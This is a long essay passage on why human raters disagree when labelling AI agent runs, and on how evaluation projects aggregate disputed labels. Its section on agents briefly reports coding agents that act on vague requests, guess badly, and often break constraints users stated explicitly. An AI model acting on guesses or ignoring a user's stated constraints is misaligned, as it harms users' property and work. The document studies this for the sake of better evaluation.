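Having each rater label the same case twice reveals how much of the disagreement is lasting. Saravanan and colleagues show that the stable part is the rate at which two raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with herself. If every rater wavers evenly between two answers, both rates are 50 per cent and the difference is zero. If the raters are evenly split and never change their answers, the difference is 50 points. Repeats can't separate raters who waver from raters who have no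 opinion, so the form also needs a "can't tell" option. The proof assumes that a rater's two labels are independent. Raters who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, which makes the stable part look too large.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items for each of four language tasks, then relabel them two weeks later. The workers changed about 25 per cent of their answers, and even the most consistent worker changed 18.5 per cent. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the subtraction above to the published figures.

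| Task | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with herself | Stable share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the post offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 19% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 34% |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 18% |

On these items, most of the disagreement between two people was no greater than one person's disagreement with her own judgments two weeks later. However, the researchers had picked items on which earlier raters disagreed, and 14 of the 30 people who started did not finish. Experts who judge agents' runs may be more consistent, but nobody appears to have measured how often they agree with their own earlier judgments. Such measurements are rare. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported any among more than 80,000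 in computational linguistics.

Relabelling was meant to reveal the cause of a disagreement as well as its size. If raters disagree with each other but each gives the same label again, they probably have different but settled views. If they also change their own labels, the item may be ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. The experts agreed poorly (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), and their categories did not match the patterns of consistency within and between raters. Relabelling can therefore show that a disagreement is stable, but the other tests are needed to find out whether the raters have different readings or different standards.

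### Is the variation mostly error?

Projects traditionally take the majority label and treat the others as mistakes. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged this practice in articles such as *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), arguing that disagreement is informative because it can be a sign that a text is vague or ambiguous. In 2022, Barbara Plank introduced the term *human label variation*, which *EVADE* (2025) explains as cases where annotators give the same item different but plausible labels.

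Much of the evidence comes from a task in which people read two sentences and judge whether the second is true if the first is. For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 50 people rate each pair of sentences on a sliding scale. They reasoned that if disagreement were only noise, the ratings should form a single bell curve around the true answer. After removing unreliable raters, they fitted curves to some of the ratings for each of 496 pairs and tested them on the rest. For 20 per cent of the pairs, the ratings had a substantial second cluster. For example, people were split over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully.

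The other 80 per cent showed no substantial second cluster. Even where there is one, it shows only that the disagreement is not random, since many people can make the same mistake. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a similar task in which typically only one label was correct, and attributes the raters' disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. Keeping both labels in such a case would mean keeping a wrong one.

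Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate mistakes from legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without knowing who had written it. Some errors were plainly slips, as when one annotator explained a label for a passage about Jesuits in Asia by writing that "the speaker does not understand", and later rejected the explanation.

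The annotators rejected about 11 per cent of their own explanations and found errors of their own in 37.6 per cent of the pairs. Removing these explanations raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, partly because this method tends to remove minority opinions.

The experiment, which Plank helped carry out, supports both sides. Errors were common, but after annotators withdrew their own mistakes, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels, down from 1.76. The 37.6 per cent is probably higher than in ordinary data, because all the pairs came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Some annotators may also have changed their minds because a colleague's argument was better, not because they noticed a slip.

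People who compare chatbots' answers disagree for other reasons too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disputed comparisons from two datasets, allowing more than one cause for each. The most common cause, in 38 and 44 per cent of them, was a difference in standards about how long the answer should be. Requests that left something open played a part in 20 and 22 per cent. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a type of database). One chatbot described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt. Mistakes in the answers played a part in 14 and 24 per cent, and some raters may have missed them or minded them less than others did.

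Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual taste, not annotators' errors. But they inferred the causes from reading the examples, without asking the annotators who disagreed. No one relabeled the examples either, so the researchers had no direct way to detect errors. When three of the researchers separately assigned causes to the same examples, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.58 to 0.59.

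### What happens when researchers clarify the question

If raters disagree because their readings or standards differ, giving all raters the same reading or standard should reduce the disagreement. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues tested this for standards in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). They randomly divided 60 people into three groups, who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

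| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Go by your personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help, so telling raters to "judge what the user meant" may not be enough to give them a common standard. The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but that doesn't make the third group's labels more correct, since raters can also agree by following a wrong rule.

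The result also suggests that slips were rare. Even if they caused all the disagreement left in the third group, each person would have slipped on only about 3 per cent of posts. Abercrombie's crowdworkers changed far more of their answers about offensive posts. Those posts were harder to judge, but the crowdworkers may also have had no settled standard and applied a different one each time. A project can check this by settling the reading and the rules, then having raters relabel the same items. If the raters become more consistent with themselves, many of their earlier changes weren't slips.

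Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, come closer to clarifying a request. They used language models to add follow-up questions and answers to vague chatbot questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" One such answer might be that the user has high blood pressure. Three people then chose the better of two chatbot responses, with or without these details. The researchers measured agreement as the average share of people who gave the most common judgment.

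When people received the details but judged the same answers as before, agreement rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points across three pairs of chatbots, but none of these gains was statistically significant. When the chatbots also received the details and wrote new answers, agreement rose by 3.0 to 8.7 points, and only the largest gain was significant. The clearer request may not explain all of these gains, because people who had the details also checked each answer against them before choosing. Agreement rose more for AI judges, by 7.8 to 10.6 points when they judged the same answers as before.

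One explanation is that the details made clear what the user wanted but left raters to decide for themselves what makes a good answer. That would fit Zhang's finding that disputes about chatbots involve length more often than vague requests.

More context can even increase disagreement. In another experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people two words, then sentences containing them, then a paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. People agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but split after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. The researchers suggest that people rely on shared default meanings when they know little, and draw their own conclusions when they know more. Longer texts also take more effort to read, which may explain part of the increase. For a disputed run, it may therefore be better to show raters the email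 they missed than to have them reread two hundred steps.

### Applying this to agents

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have clarified requests to agents and measured whether raters then agreed more. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, UnderspecBench, with requests suitable for such an experiment. It contains 69 software-maintenance tasks, such as deleting an outdated branch of a project's code. Each task has 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The right action is the same for all 32.

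UnderspecBench uses a program to check what an agent changed, and no raters judge whether the agent did what the user meant. When the request named the target exactly and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 per cent of runs. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", agents still acted in about 60 per cent of runs, but did the right thing and nothing more in only 8.6 per cent of those. Vague requests therefore lead agents to guess badly, but raters might still agree, for example if they all accept the guess.

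Researchers could use the same materials to test raters by showing one recorded run to several groups, each with a different wording of the request. If people disagree more when the request contains "the old one" than when it contains the branch's name, the wording is the cause, because the agent's actions are identical.

Evidence from real users suggests that vague requests may not be the main problem. Tang and colleagues used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes where a developer objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95 per cent of these episodes, and 44.10 per cent of those misreadings involved a request that left out something important. Misreadings of incomplete requests therefore made up about one episode in eight. Agents more often broke a constraint the developer had stated explicitly (38.33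 per cent of episodes). A rater who overlooks such a constraint is missing information, and will change the label if someone points it out.

This is only indirect evidence about raters, since the study counts agents' failures and not disputes about them. It also leaves out failures that developers didn't notice or didn't mention in the chat.

Raters can also misread their own instructions. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three people to mark the points in a 56-step coding run where someone should have interrupted the agent. One marked 53 steps, apparently thinking the task was to describe each step, and relabelled the run after a clearer explanation. In the final labels, the three raters marked 6, 8 and 15 steps, but no step was marked by all three, and alpha was only 0.047. Clearing up the misunderstanding did not bring the raters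 into agreement, at least in this run. Anyone who asks raters how they read the request should also ask what question they thought they were answering.

Without these tests, even an expert may be unable to tell from the record why raters disagreed. In Tang and colleagues' study, two experts who labelled the same 100 episodes agreed on what had gone wrong 79 per cent of the time, but on why only 65 per cent of the time. For 26.85 per cent of all episodes, the chat log did not contain enough evidence to identify a cause. The record of an agent's run contains even less evidence of what a rater was thinking.

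## Whether there is a fact about what was meant

A project that treats raters' labels as the truth relies on an argument that it rarely spells out:

1. The requester had a definite intention that covers the case.
2. The evidence available to raters is enough to show what that intention was.
3. Competent raters read that evidence correctly.
4. So the label they share is the truth about what the requester meant.

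If the first three statements are true, so is the fourth. But the people running a project usually have only the labels, so they see that raters agree and assume the other statements are true.

### Three users who send the same message

Suppose Gwen, Hana and Iris each write "cancel the subscriptions I'm not using", and each subscribes to a tax program she opens only in spring. Gwen thought of the program as she wrote and meant to keep it. Hana didn't think of it, but would say "keep it" however anyone asked her. Iris didn't think of it either, and would keep it if someone mentioned her tax return but drop it if someone mentioned the renewal price. The agent cancels the program for all three.

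The agent went against Gwen's intention. Iris had no intention about the tax program, so raters who mark her run as a failure aren't reporting what she intended, even if they agree with each other. Hana's case is harder to judge because it is unclear whether an intention can cover something the person never thought about.

Even Gwen's intention may not appear in the record. Her message, her card statements and her three months without a sign-in would look the same if she had hired an accountant and given up the program. An email about next year's return would settle the matter, but without one, raters can only guess from what most people would want. They can also overlook evidence in the record. If the account page lists a sign-in every April for five years, three raters who check only the last three months will agree on the wrong answer.

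### Meaning as what the speaker intended

One view is that a request means whatever the person who made it intended. The classic statement of this view is Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which holds that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to affect an audience through their recognition of that intention. Suppose someone wants to let a man know that his wife is too familiar with someone else. A photograph would make him suspicious even if he found it by accident. A drawing would do so only if he realized that whoever drew it wanted to tell him something, so only the drawing means something in Grice's sense. A request is like the drawing because it works only if the recipient recognizes it as a request.

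This view explains how people can mean something more specific than their words. Someone who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump, and listeners know this because they can see what the speaker is trying to do. The view also separates what people mean from what they hope to gain, because Grice counts only the effect that depends on the audience recognizing the speaker's intention. Gwen may hope to save $50 a month, but that isn't part of what her message means, so a rater shouldn't fail the run because she saved only $40.

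*A Change of Meaning, Not a Change of Mind* (Leschert, 1992) quotes a related distinction that the literary critic E. D. Hirsch drew in 1967. A text's *meaning* is what its author meant by the words, and its *significance* is how that meaning relates to anything else, such as a reader or a later situation. If Gwen sees her next bank statement and is glad that the tax program is gone, the significance of her request has changed but its meaning hasn't, so the run still fails on intent match.

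Hana's case is a problem for this view, because she had no thought about the tax program for anyone to recover. Hirsch's answer, in a later essay that Weinsheimer discusses in *History and the Future of Meaning*, is that an intention can cover new cases as a concept covers examples, whether or not the speaker had them in mind. When Shakespeare writes of "marble" in Sonnet 55, he means things that last long but not forever, and a modern reader can add examples that Shakespeare never saw. In the same way, if Hana meant "the services I've given up", her request excluded the tax program without her having to list it. Requests could hardly work otherwise, since nobody who asks an agent to delete spam has every message in mind.

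Several concepts may fit what the speaker had in mind. "Services I've given up", "services I haven't opened lately" and "services that aren't worth the price" all cover Hana's film-streaming service, language course and fitness app, and differ only on the tax program. Hirsch accepted that a meaning can survive a small change in content but not a big one, and left the boundary to an "ad hoc judgment about the closeness of two contents". Two raters could make that judgment differently without either misreading the request. Hana's steady answers are some reason to think that "given up" was her concept all along. Iris gives no steady answer, so we lack that reason in her case.

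Asking the requester doesn't always establish what was meant. Grice noticed that a speaker who has to explain an earlier remark sometimes decides how to take it instead of remembering what it meant. He thought this happened only in a few very difficult cases, such as a philosopher explaining an unclear passage. It probably happens more often with requests to agents, because people delegate an hour's work in one line and leave the details for later.

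### Meaning as what a reasonable audience would understand

On a rival view, the meaning of a request is what a sensible person would take from it, whatever the speaker had in mind. The best-known attack on intentions comes from literary criticism. *The Intentional Fallacy* (Wimsatt and Beardsley, 1946) argues that the author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a poem. If the poet succeeded, the poem shows what the poet was trying to do, and if not, critics have to look for evidence outside the poem, in letters or diaries, and are no longer judging the poem.

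Wimsatt and Beardsley make an exception for "practical messages", which they say succeed only if the reader correctly infers the intention. A request to cancel subscriptions is a practical message, so their argument is no reason for raters to ignore what the user intended.

Contract law provides a better case for the reasonable audience. In *Hotchkiss v. National City Bank of New York* (1911), the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a contract has, strictly speaking, nothing to do with what the parties personally intended. He added that even if twenty bishops testified to a party's private meaning, the words would normally keep their usual meaning. The Second Circuit, a US appeals court, quoted part of his opinion in *C. H. Pope & Co. v. Bibb Mfg. Co.* (1923). British courts take a similar approach. In *Arnold v Britton* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked what a reasonable person with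 the parties' background knowledge would have understood, and disregarded evidence of what either party privately intended.

The reason is that both parties to a contract have to be able to rely on its words. Similarly, an agent can act only on the information it can get, so it seems unfair to fail it for missing a wish that nobody could have inferred. Hirsch himself partly accepted this view in *Objective Interpretation* (1960), which limits the meaning of a text to what other people can understand under the norms of the language, even if they have to work hard at it. If Gwen gave no sign that she wanted to keep the tax program, her wish would not be part of what her message meant.

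But a reasonable guess justifies a good label for the agent's process, not the claim that the agent did what the user meant. The agent is also spending the user's money on her behalf, so unlike the other party to a contract, it has no bargain of its own to protect.

Even contract law takes some account of intentions. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson describe the American rules in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008). If both parties gave a term the same meaning, that meaning applies. If they gave it different meanings and only one of them knew this, the other party's meaning applies. So if the agent had read Gwen's email about next year's return, her meaning would apply under these rules too.

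The reasonable-audience view also changes what raters' agreement is evidence of. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, propose that courts settle disputes over wording by surveying a large, representative group of people and adopting the majority's reading. If no reading clearly wins, the term counts as ambiguous (Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues, *Interpreting a Contract*). Under this proposal, the majority's answer decides the meaning rather than estimating one that exists independently of the survey, so a large enough survey can't get it wrong.

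A project could adopt the same rule for agents, but three raters are too few to replace a large survey, and they may lack the background knowledge that the UK Supreme Court assumes a reasonable person has. Raters who never saw the email can't show what the instruction would mean to a reader who knew everything the agent could have known.

The words of a request don't determine which of these views a project should take. Hirsch, in *The Aims of Interpretation*, admits that the author's intention isn't the only possible standard, and says the choice of standard is an ethical one. Leschert reports that Hirsch's moral argument for choosing the author's meaning is that using people's words without regard for what they meant is like using the people themselves. That argument is stronger for a request than for a poem, because the person who made the request has to live with the result.

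### When there may be nothing to find

Both views assume that the request has a meaning that covers the tax program. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a reason to doubt that meanings are ever so definite. In his example, a linguist studying an unknown language sees a rabbit run past and hears a local person say "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could equally refer to parts of a rabbit or to a stage in a rabbit's life. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argued that different translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say or do, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. Donald Davidson extended the problem to beliefs and desires. In his account, an interpreter has to work out what people believe, what they want and what their words mean all at once, and more than one combination may fit the evidence equally well.

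This kind of doubt matters less for labels than it may seem. If Quine is right, every request is indeterminate, including those on which all raters agree, so his argument can't explain why raters split over the tax software and not over the film-streaming service. His rival translations also fit the same behaviour. An agent would cancel the same thing whether "subscription" refers to a lasting arrangement or to a series of monthly stages. But the readings of "not using" lead to different actions, and Hana's reactions would show which one suits her.

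Iris's case is a more serious problem because her reactions don't fit any one reading. Psychologists call preferences that people form while being asked about them *constructed preferences*. If Iris forms hers this way, whoever asks her about the tax program helps create the answer.

People who judge AI output may form their standards in a similar way. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) links criteria drift to the outputs people see. It raises the possibility that criteria would settle after another hour or two of grading, but the study was too short to test this. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and lay users listed their criteria before and after seeing outputs. Afterwards, they were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability, and some earlier themes became less common.

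These changes don't prove that people had no standards at the start. *Who Validates the Validators?* compares the drift to teachers revising a marking scheme after seeing their students' common mistakes. Those teachers may be discovering what they always cared about. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* asks how much of the change is real drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs participants saw.

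An experiment could help to show whether people discover what they meant or invent it when asked. Researchers could remind a random half of users that they file a tax return each year, remind the other half what the program costs, and then ask everyone whether they had meant to keep it. If 80 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second say yes, at least 30 per cent of users would answer differently depending on the reminder. Both reminders should mention only things that users already know, because new information could change what they want now, which is not evidence of what they meant earlier.

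### Readers who think most people agree with them

Raters may not notice that a request is unclear. Solan and colleagues tested how well people can tell whether others share their reading of an insurance policy. They gave one of two stories to each of 120 people waiting at a park concession stand. In one, workers fell ill after breathing contaminated sand, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the other, blasting on a neighbour's land damaged a house, and the question was whether "earth movement" had. Each person answered and then estimated how many out of 100 participants would give the same answer. The researchers later gave the same stories to 64 judges.

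| Group and story | Yes | No | Can't decide | Average overestimate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, pollution | 27 | 25 | 8 | 19.4 points |
| Laypeople, earth movement | 24 | 24 | 12 | 23.5 points |
| Judges, pollution | 4 | 20 | 9 | 25.9 points |
| Judges, earth movement | 7 | 22 | 2 | 15.0 points |

Laypeople were split almost evenly, but those on each side thought they were in the majority. Judges agreed with each other more often, but those in the minority didn't realize they were in the minority. The seven judges who counted the blasting as earth movement made up 23 per cent of their group, and on average they expected 71 per cent of judges to agree with them. Psychologists call this *false consensus bias*. Solan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which warning people about the bias did not noticeably reduce it.

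Only 20 of the 120 laypeople chose "can't decide", even though the rest split about evenly. A "can't tell" box on a rating form will therefore miss many of the requests that would divide raters. Overconfidence can also keep people from looking for more evidence. A judge who thinks a contract is clear may refuse to consider other evidence of what the parties intended, and a rater who thinks "not using" is clear has little reason to search two hundred steps for an email.

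Two insurance terms are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) found the same bias in a much larger study, *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*. They recruited 1,380 people and wrote 46 sets of stories about 25 insurance terms. Each set had one version that the researchers thought the policy clearly covered, one they thought it clearly did not, and one that people could dispute. In one disputable version, a policy covers damage from winds of at least 55 miles an hour, and such a wind drives lake waves into a house. People overestimated agreement about the disputable versions by 15.3 points on average.

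People's estimates also hardly changed with the actual level of agreement. In the researchers' statistical model, when the share of people who gave an answer rose by 10 percentage points, estimates of that share rose by only about 2. In some cases where nearly everyone agreed, people slightly underestimated the agreement. So raters may be unable to tell a clear request from a disputed one, which is a bigger problem than overconfidence alone.

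The researchers made similar mistakes. Only 72 per cent of answers were "no" for the versions they had designed to be clearly not covered, and in a few sets people answered all three versions in much the same way. Anyone who writes test requests for agents could easily do the same, so an author's feeling that a request has one obvious reading is weak evidence that it does.

### From agreement to accuracy

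The usual way to get from agreement to truth is a short calculation. Suppose that every run has a correct yes/no label, that two raters each give it with probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

a = [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

Studies of web and phone agents found about 89 per cent agreement. At that level, the square root is √0.78 = 0.883 and *a* is 0.94. Raters who were right only 6 per cent of the time would agree just as often, so the calculation has to assume that raters do better than chance. They might not on a batch of requests like the one about subscriptions, if they all go by recent sign-ins.

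Without the assumption that errors are independent, 89 per cent agreement doesn't give an estimate of the raters' average accuracy, only an upper limit. In 100 runs, the raters disagree on 11, and exactly one of them is wrong each time. They therefore make at least 11 mistakes between them, or 5.5 each on average, so their average accuracy can't be above 94.5 per cent. There is no useful lower limit, because the labels don't show how many of the 89 matching pairs are wrong. The estimate of 94 per cent is almost the highest accuracy possible because independence implies that both raters are wrong on only about one run in 300.

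The next table shows how quickly accuracy falls if some runs mislead every rater. Agreement is 89 per cent in every row, and errors on the remaining runs are independent.

| Runs that mislead everyone | Accuracy on the other runs | Accuracy on all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 94% |
| 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 10% | 93% | 84% |
| 20% | 93% | 74% |

The estimate can also be too high when errors are independent but some runs are harder to judge than others. *Beyond Consensus* had 14 language models judge each other's feedback on 366 faulty computer programs. Most of the models accepted at least 96 per cent of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25 per cent of incorrect ones. Suppose two judges accept 96 per cent of correct outputs, catch 25 per cent of incorrect ones, and make independent mistakes. If 90 per cent of the outputs are correct, the judges will agree 89 per cent of the time, and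 the formula will put their accuracy at 94 per cent. Their real accuracy is 89 per cent, and each of them misses three quarters of the incorrect outputs. A majority vote of three such judges catches even fewer incorrect outputs, only 16 per cent.

### What the Dawid and Skene model assumes

In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a model that can handle judges like these. It estimates two error rates for each rater, one for runs that really succeeded and one for runs that really failed, without needing an answer key. The calculation starts from the majority labels and works out how often each rater departs from them. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each run is to be a success, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate:

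P(success | labels) ∝ P(success) × the product, over raters, of P(rater's label | success)

The same formula gives the probability of failure, and the two probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The new probabilities are then used to update the error rates, and the calculation repeats until the numbers stop changing. Two raters are too few for this, because their labels give three independent proportions and the model has five unknowns. With three raters, there are seven proportions and seven unknowns.

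A simpler version shows how the model can grade raters without an answer key. If each rater is equally accurate on good and bad runs, then for two raters with accuracies *a* and *b*,

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah label a large batch. Dana and Eli agree on 90 per cent of the runs, Dana and Farah on 86 per cent, and Eli and Farah on 82 per cent. The three equations have one solution in which all three raters do better than chance, with Dana right 97 per cent of the time, Eli 92 per cent and Farah 88 per cent.

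The method assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. Suppose instead that Farah is right about all 100 runs in a batch, while Dana and Eli wrongly pass the same 20, in which the agent cancelled something that the user opens once a year. Dana and Eli agree on every run, and each agrees with Farah on 80. The equations then give Dana and Eli an accuracy of 100 per cent and Farah 80 per cent. The full model makes the same mistake, because the perfect agreement between Dana and Eli raises their estimated accuracy. A project that used it would give less weight to Farah, the only rater who understood the users.

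The model also assumes that every run has a true label. It may give a probability near one half for Iris's run, but that would mean either "success" or "failure" could be the true label. The model has no output for a run where neither is true. The formula for two raters has the same limitation. If every case in a batch were like hers, raters would have no correct labels to match, but 89 per cent agreement would still produce an accuracy of 94 per cent.

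### What disagreement can and cannot show

If a yes/no question has a right answer, one of two raters who disagree must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Im's two raters still disagreed about policy compliance on 31 of 120 runs after their meeting. If each of those runs either complied or didn't, the raters were wrong on average at least 13 per cent of the time. Agreement does not prove that raters are competent.

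It is less clear whether disagreement shows that the evidence is insufficient. American courts have taken opposite views, as Solan and colleagues recount. In 1934, an Ohio court held that an insurance clause is ambiguous if courts in many places have reached conflicting readings of it. A federal appeals court rejected that reasoning in 1992, saying that it had to decide for itself whether the language was plain. Solan and colleagues side with the Ohio court, arguing that disagreement is better evidence of ambiguity than any one judge's confidence, since judges are equally confident of readings that can't all be right.

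Their argument applies to raters too, but only after the project has ruled out slips, missed passages and differing standards. If careful people still read the request differently, the record probably doesn't settle what the user meant. But agreement doesn't prove that the record settles it, because agreement can come from a shared assumption. Solan and colleagues quote Noam Chomsky's suggestion that a listener starts by assuming that the speaker is just like him, then adjusts for the differences he notices. Raters with similar lives may all miss the same differences between themselves and the user.

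Disagreement among raters is least informative about whether the requester had a definite intention. In an English case from 1864, two merchants had agreed on a shipment of cotton from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships with that name were due to sail, in October and December, and the buyer refused the cotton that came on the later one. The court accepted that the parties had different ships in mind, so there was no contract. The wording fit both ships, but each merchant had a definite one in mind. Similarly, raters could split evenly over both Gwen's run and Iris's, even though only Gwen had made up her mind.

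Asking the requester more than once and in different ways would give better evidence. If the answer changes with the wording, that suggests the requester had no settled intention, at least about that subscription. A steady answer is harder to interpret. If Iris says "keep it" on Monday because someone mentioned her tax return, she may say so again on Friday only because she remembers her first answer.

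## Turning disputed labels into a standard

A project has to decide what to record for each run, even when nobody can be sure what the user meant. If three raters split two to one, it can take the majority label, ask people to discuss the run, leave the run out, keep all three labels, or use a statistical model that gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate. The choice can change which agent ranks higher.

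Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 100 tasks, and three raters label every run.

| Raters who passed the run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 60 runs | 80 runs |
| Two | 30 runs | 4 runs |
| One | 0 runs | 6 runs |
| None | 10 runs | 10 runs |

The same labels give these success rates:

| How the project settles disputes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 84% |
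| Adjudication, if the odd rater out is right half the time | 75% | 85% |
| Dropping disputed runs | 86% | 89% |
| Keeping the share of raters who passed each run | 80% | 85% |
| Weighting by a model | 89% | 86% |

The last row assumes the model estimates that each rater is right 90 per cent of the time and that 85 per cent of runs succeed.

Majority vote and the model put A first because they count its 30 two-to-one passes as successes, or nearly so. That is correct if the dissenting raters made careless mistakes. But if each dissenter was the only rater to read an email about next year's tax return, A failed all 30 runs and its real success rate is 60 per cent. The best method therefore depends on why raters disagree. Voting works when the mistakes are careless and scattered, and rechecking the record works when raters missed evidence. If raters read the request differently, the project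 needs to ask the requester what they meant. A requester like Iris may have no settled answer, in which case the project should record the run as unresolved.

Dropping disputed runs leaves A with 70 runs and B with 90, so the agents no longer face the same tasks. Removing unclear items before anyone labels them is safer, because the decision can't favour one agent. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* removed about 6 per cent of its criteria this way, including demands for the "most up-to-date" information with no date to check against. The scores then apply only to clear requests, but real users also send unclear ones.

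The probability that a run succeeded can differ from the share of raters who passed it. If successes and failures are equally common and each rater is right 90 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of success by nine and a fail divides them by nine. When two of three independent raters pass a run, the odds of success are therefore nine to one. That is a probability of 90 per cent, although only 67 per cent of the raters passed the run.

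### Stable rankings can be wrong

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses such probabilities as partial credit. It estimates each rater's error rates, much as Dawid and Skene's model does, but an item with a 70 per cent chance of being correct adds 0.7 to the system's total instead of being rounded to success or failure. The aim is a ranking that stays the same when some raters are left out.

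The researchers argue that majority vote can't be perfectly stable if a single vote decides any item, since leaving out that rater may flip the label. But their own results show that a flipped label changes the ranking of two systems only if their scores are close. In one dataset, three people judged whether each of 953 summary sentences was factually supported, and they split two to one on about a third. The two systems still ranked in the same order whichever raters the researchers left out.

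The new method helped most on MT-Bench, a set of human judgments of six chatbots' answers, where two raters agreed only 53 per cent of the time. When the researchers left out raters at random, the standard deviation of a chatbot's rank was 0.26 under majority vote and 0.20 under the new method. With all 65 raters, the two methods gave the same ranking, although one chatbot's score rose from 0.48 to 0.62.

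The results were worse with only two raters, who had judged 39 medical summaries by six systems. Five of the six systems changed rank depending on the method, and the new method was less stable than majority vote (0.59 against 0.50). Projects with only two raters should take this result more seriously than the one from MT-Bench.

Bonagiri and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the right answers. Their published figures show exceptions to their claim that their method consistently had lower error than majority vote. With three labels per item, the method's mean squared error was 0.0057, against 0.0048 for majority vote. When 40 per cent of the simulated raters were adversarial, the method's error was much lower than majority vote's (0.0055 against 0.0084), though majority vote still put almost 99 per cent of pairs of systems in the right order.

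The researchers argue mathematically that their rankings become stable as the number of items grows. The argument assumes that the model describes the raters correctly, that the data are enough to estimate the raters' error rates, and that no two systems are equally good. It also assumes that raters' errors are independent once an item's true quality is known, which the researchers admit may fail if raters share biases. If every rater passes runs that end with a confident message, any subset of raters will favour the agent that writes such messages, so the ranking will be stable but may be wrong. None of their data came from agents carrying out tasks, so the size of the effect on agent rankings is also unknown.

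### Runs that nobody reopens

Discussing a disputed label can bring up evidence that a vote would miss. The experts who labelled runs for Lù and colleagues discussed their disagreements, and could check the website itself when the screenshots weren't enough. *OSReward (2026)*, a test of automatic judges for computer-use agents, has two senior reviewers examine each disputed run and decide together without voting. It discards some runs with quality problems instead of labelling them.

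In *OSReward*, a verdict is final if the first raters all agree. If three raters all passed the run that cancelled the tax program, the senior reviewers would never see it. A project can catch some of these mistakes by sending the senior reviewers a mix of unanimous and disputed runs, without telling them which are which. Raters should also write down their evidence before they discuss a run, so that the most confident person doesn't settle every dispute.

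Adjudicated labels can make people look more accurate than they are. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, two groups independently judged whether outputs met 2,458 criteria. They agreed on 90.4 per cent, and the researchers rechecked the evidence for the rest. Against the final labels, people's balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on criteria that the output met and on those it didn't) was 94.5 per cent on research reports and 90.5 per cent on coding runs. The best automatic judges scored 94.7 and 89.4 per cent.

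The human scores appear to come from the same labels that produced the answer key, so they don't establish that the best judges are as accurate as people, or that both are right more than nine times in ten. Where the two groups agreed, both count as right, and where they disagreed, exactly one does. They agreed on 90.4 per cent of cases, so their average plain accuracy had to be 90.4 + 9.6/2 = 95.2 per cent, however many mistakes they shared.

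### Agreeing with people as often as people agree

Developers often defend an automatic judge by saying that it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Rosset and colleagues make this claim for their judge of web agents. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume (2026)*, a study of meeting summaries, calls agreement between people "the ceiling" and says that a judge that reaches it performs at human level. An earlier work, *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, compared seven people with a program that worked out the structure of compound nouns. The people agreed with each other 80.3 per cent of the time, and the work tentatively concluded that the program was already close to the best possible performance without more context.

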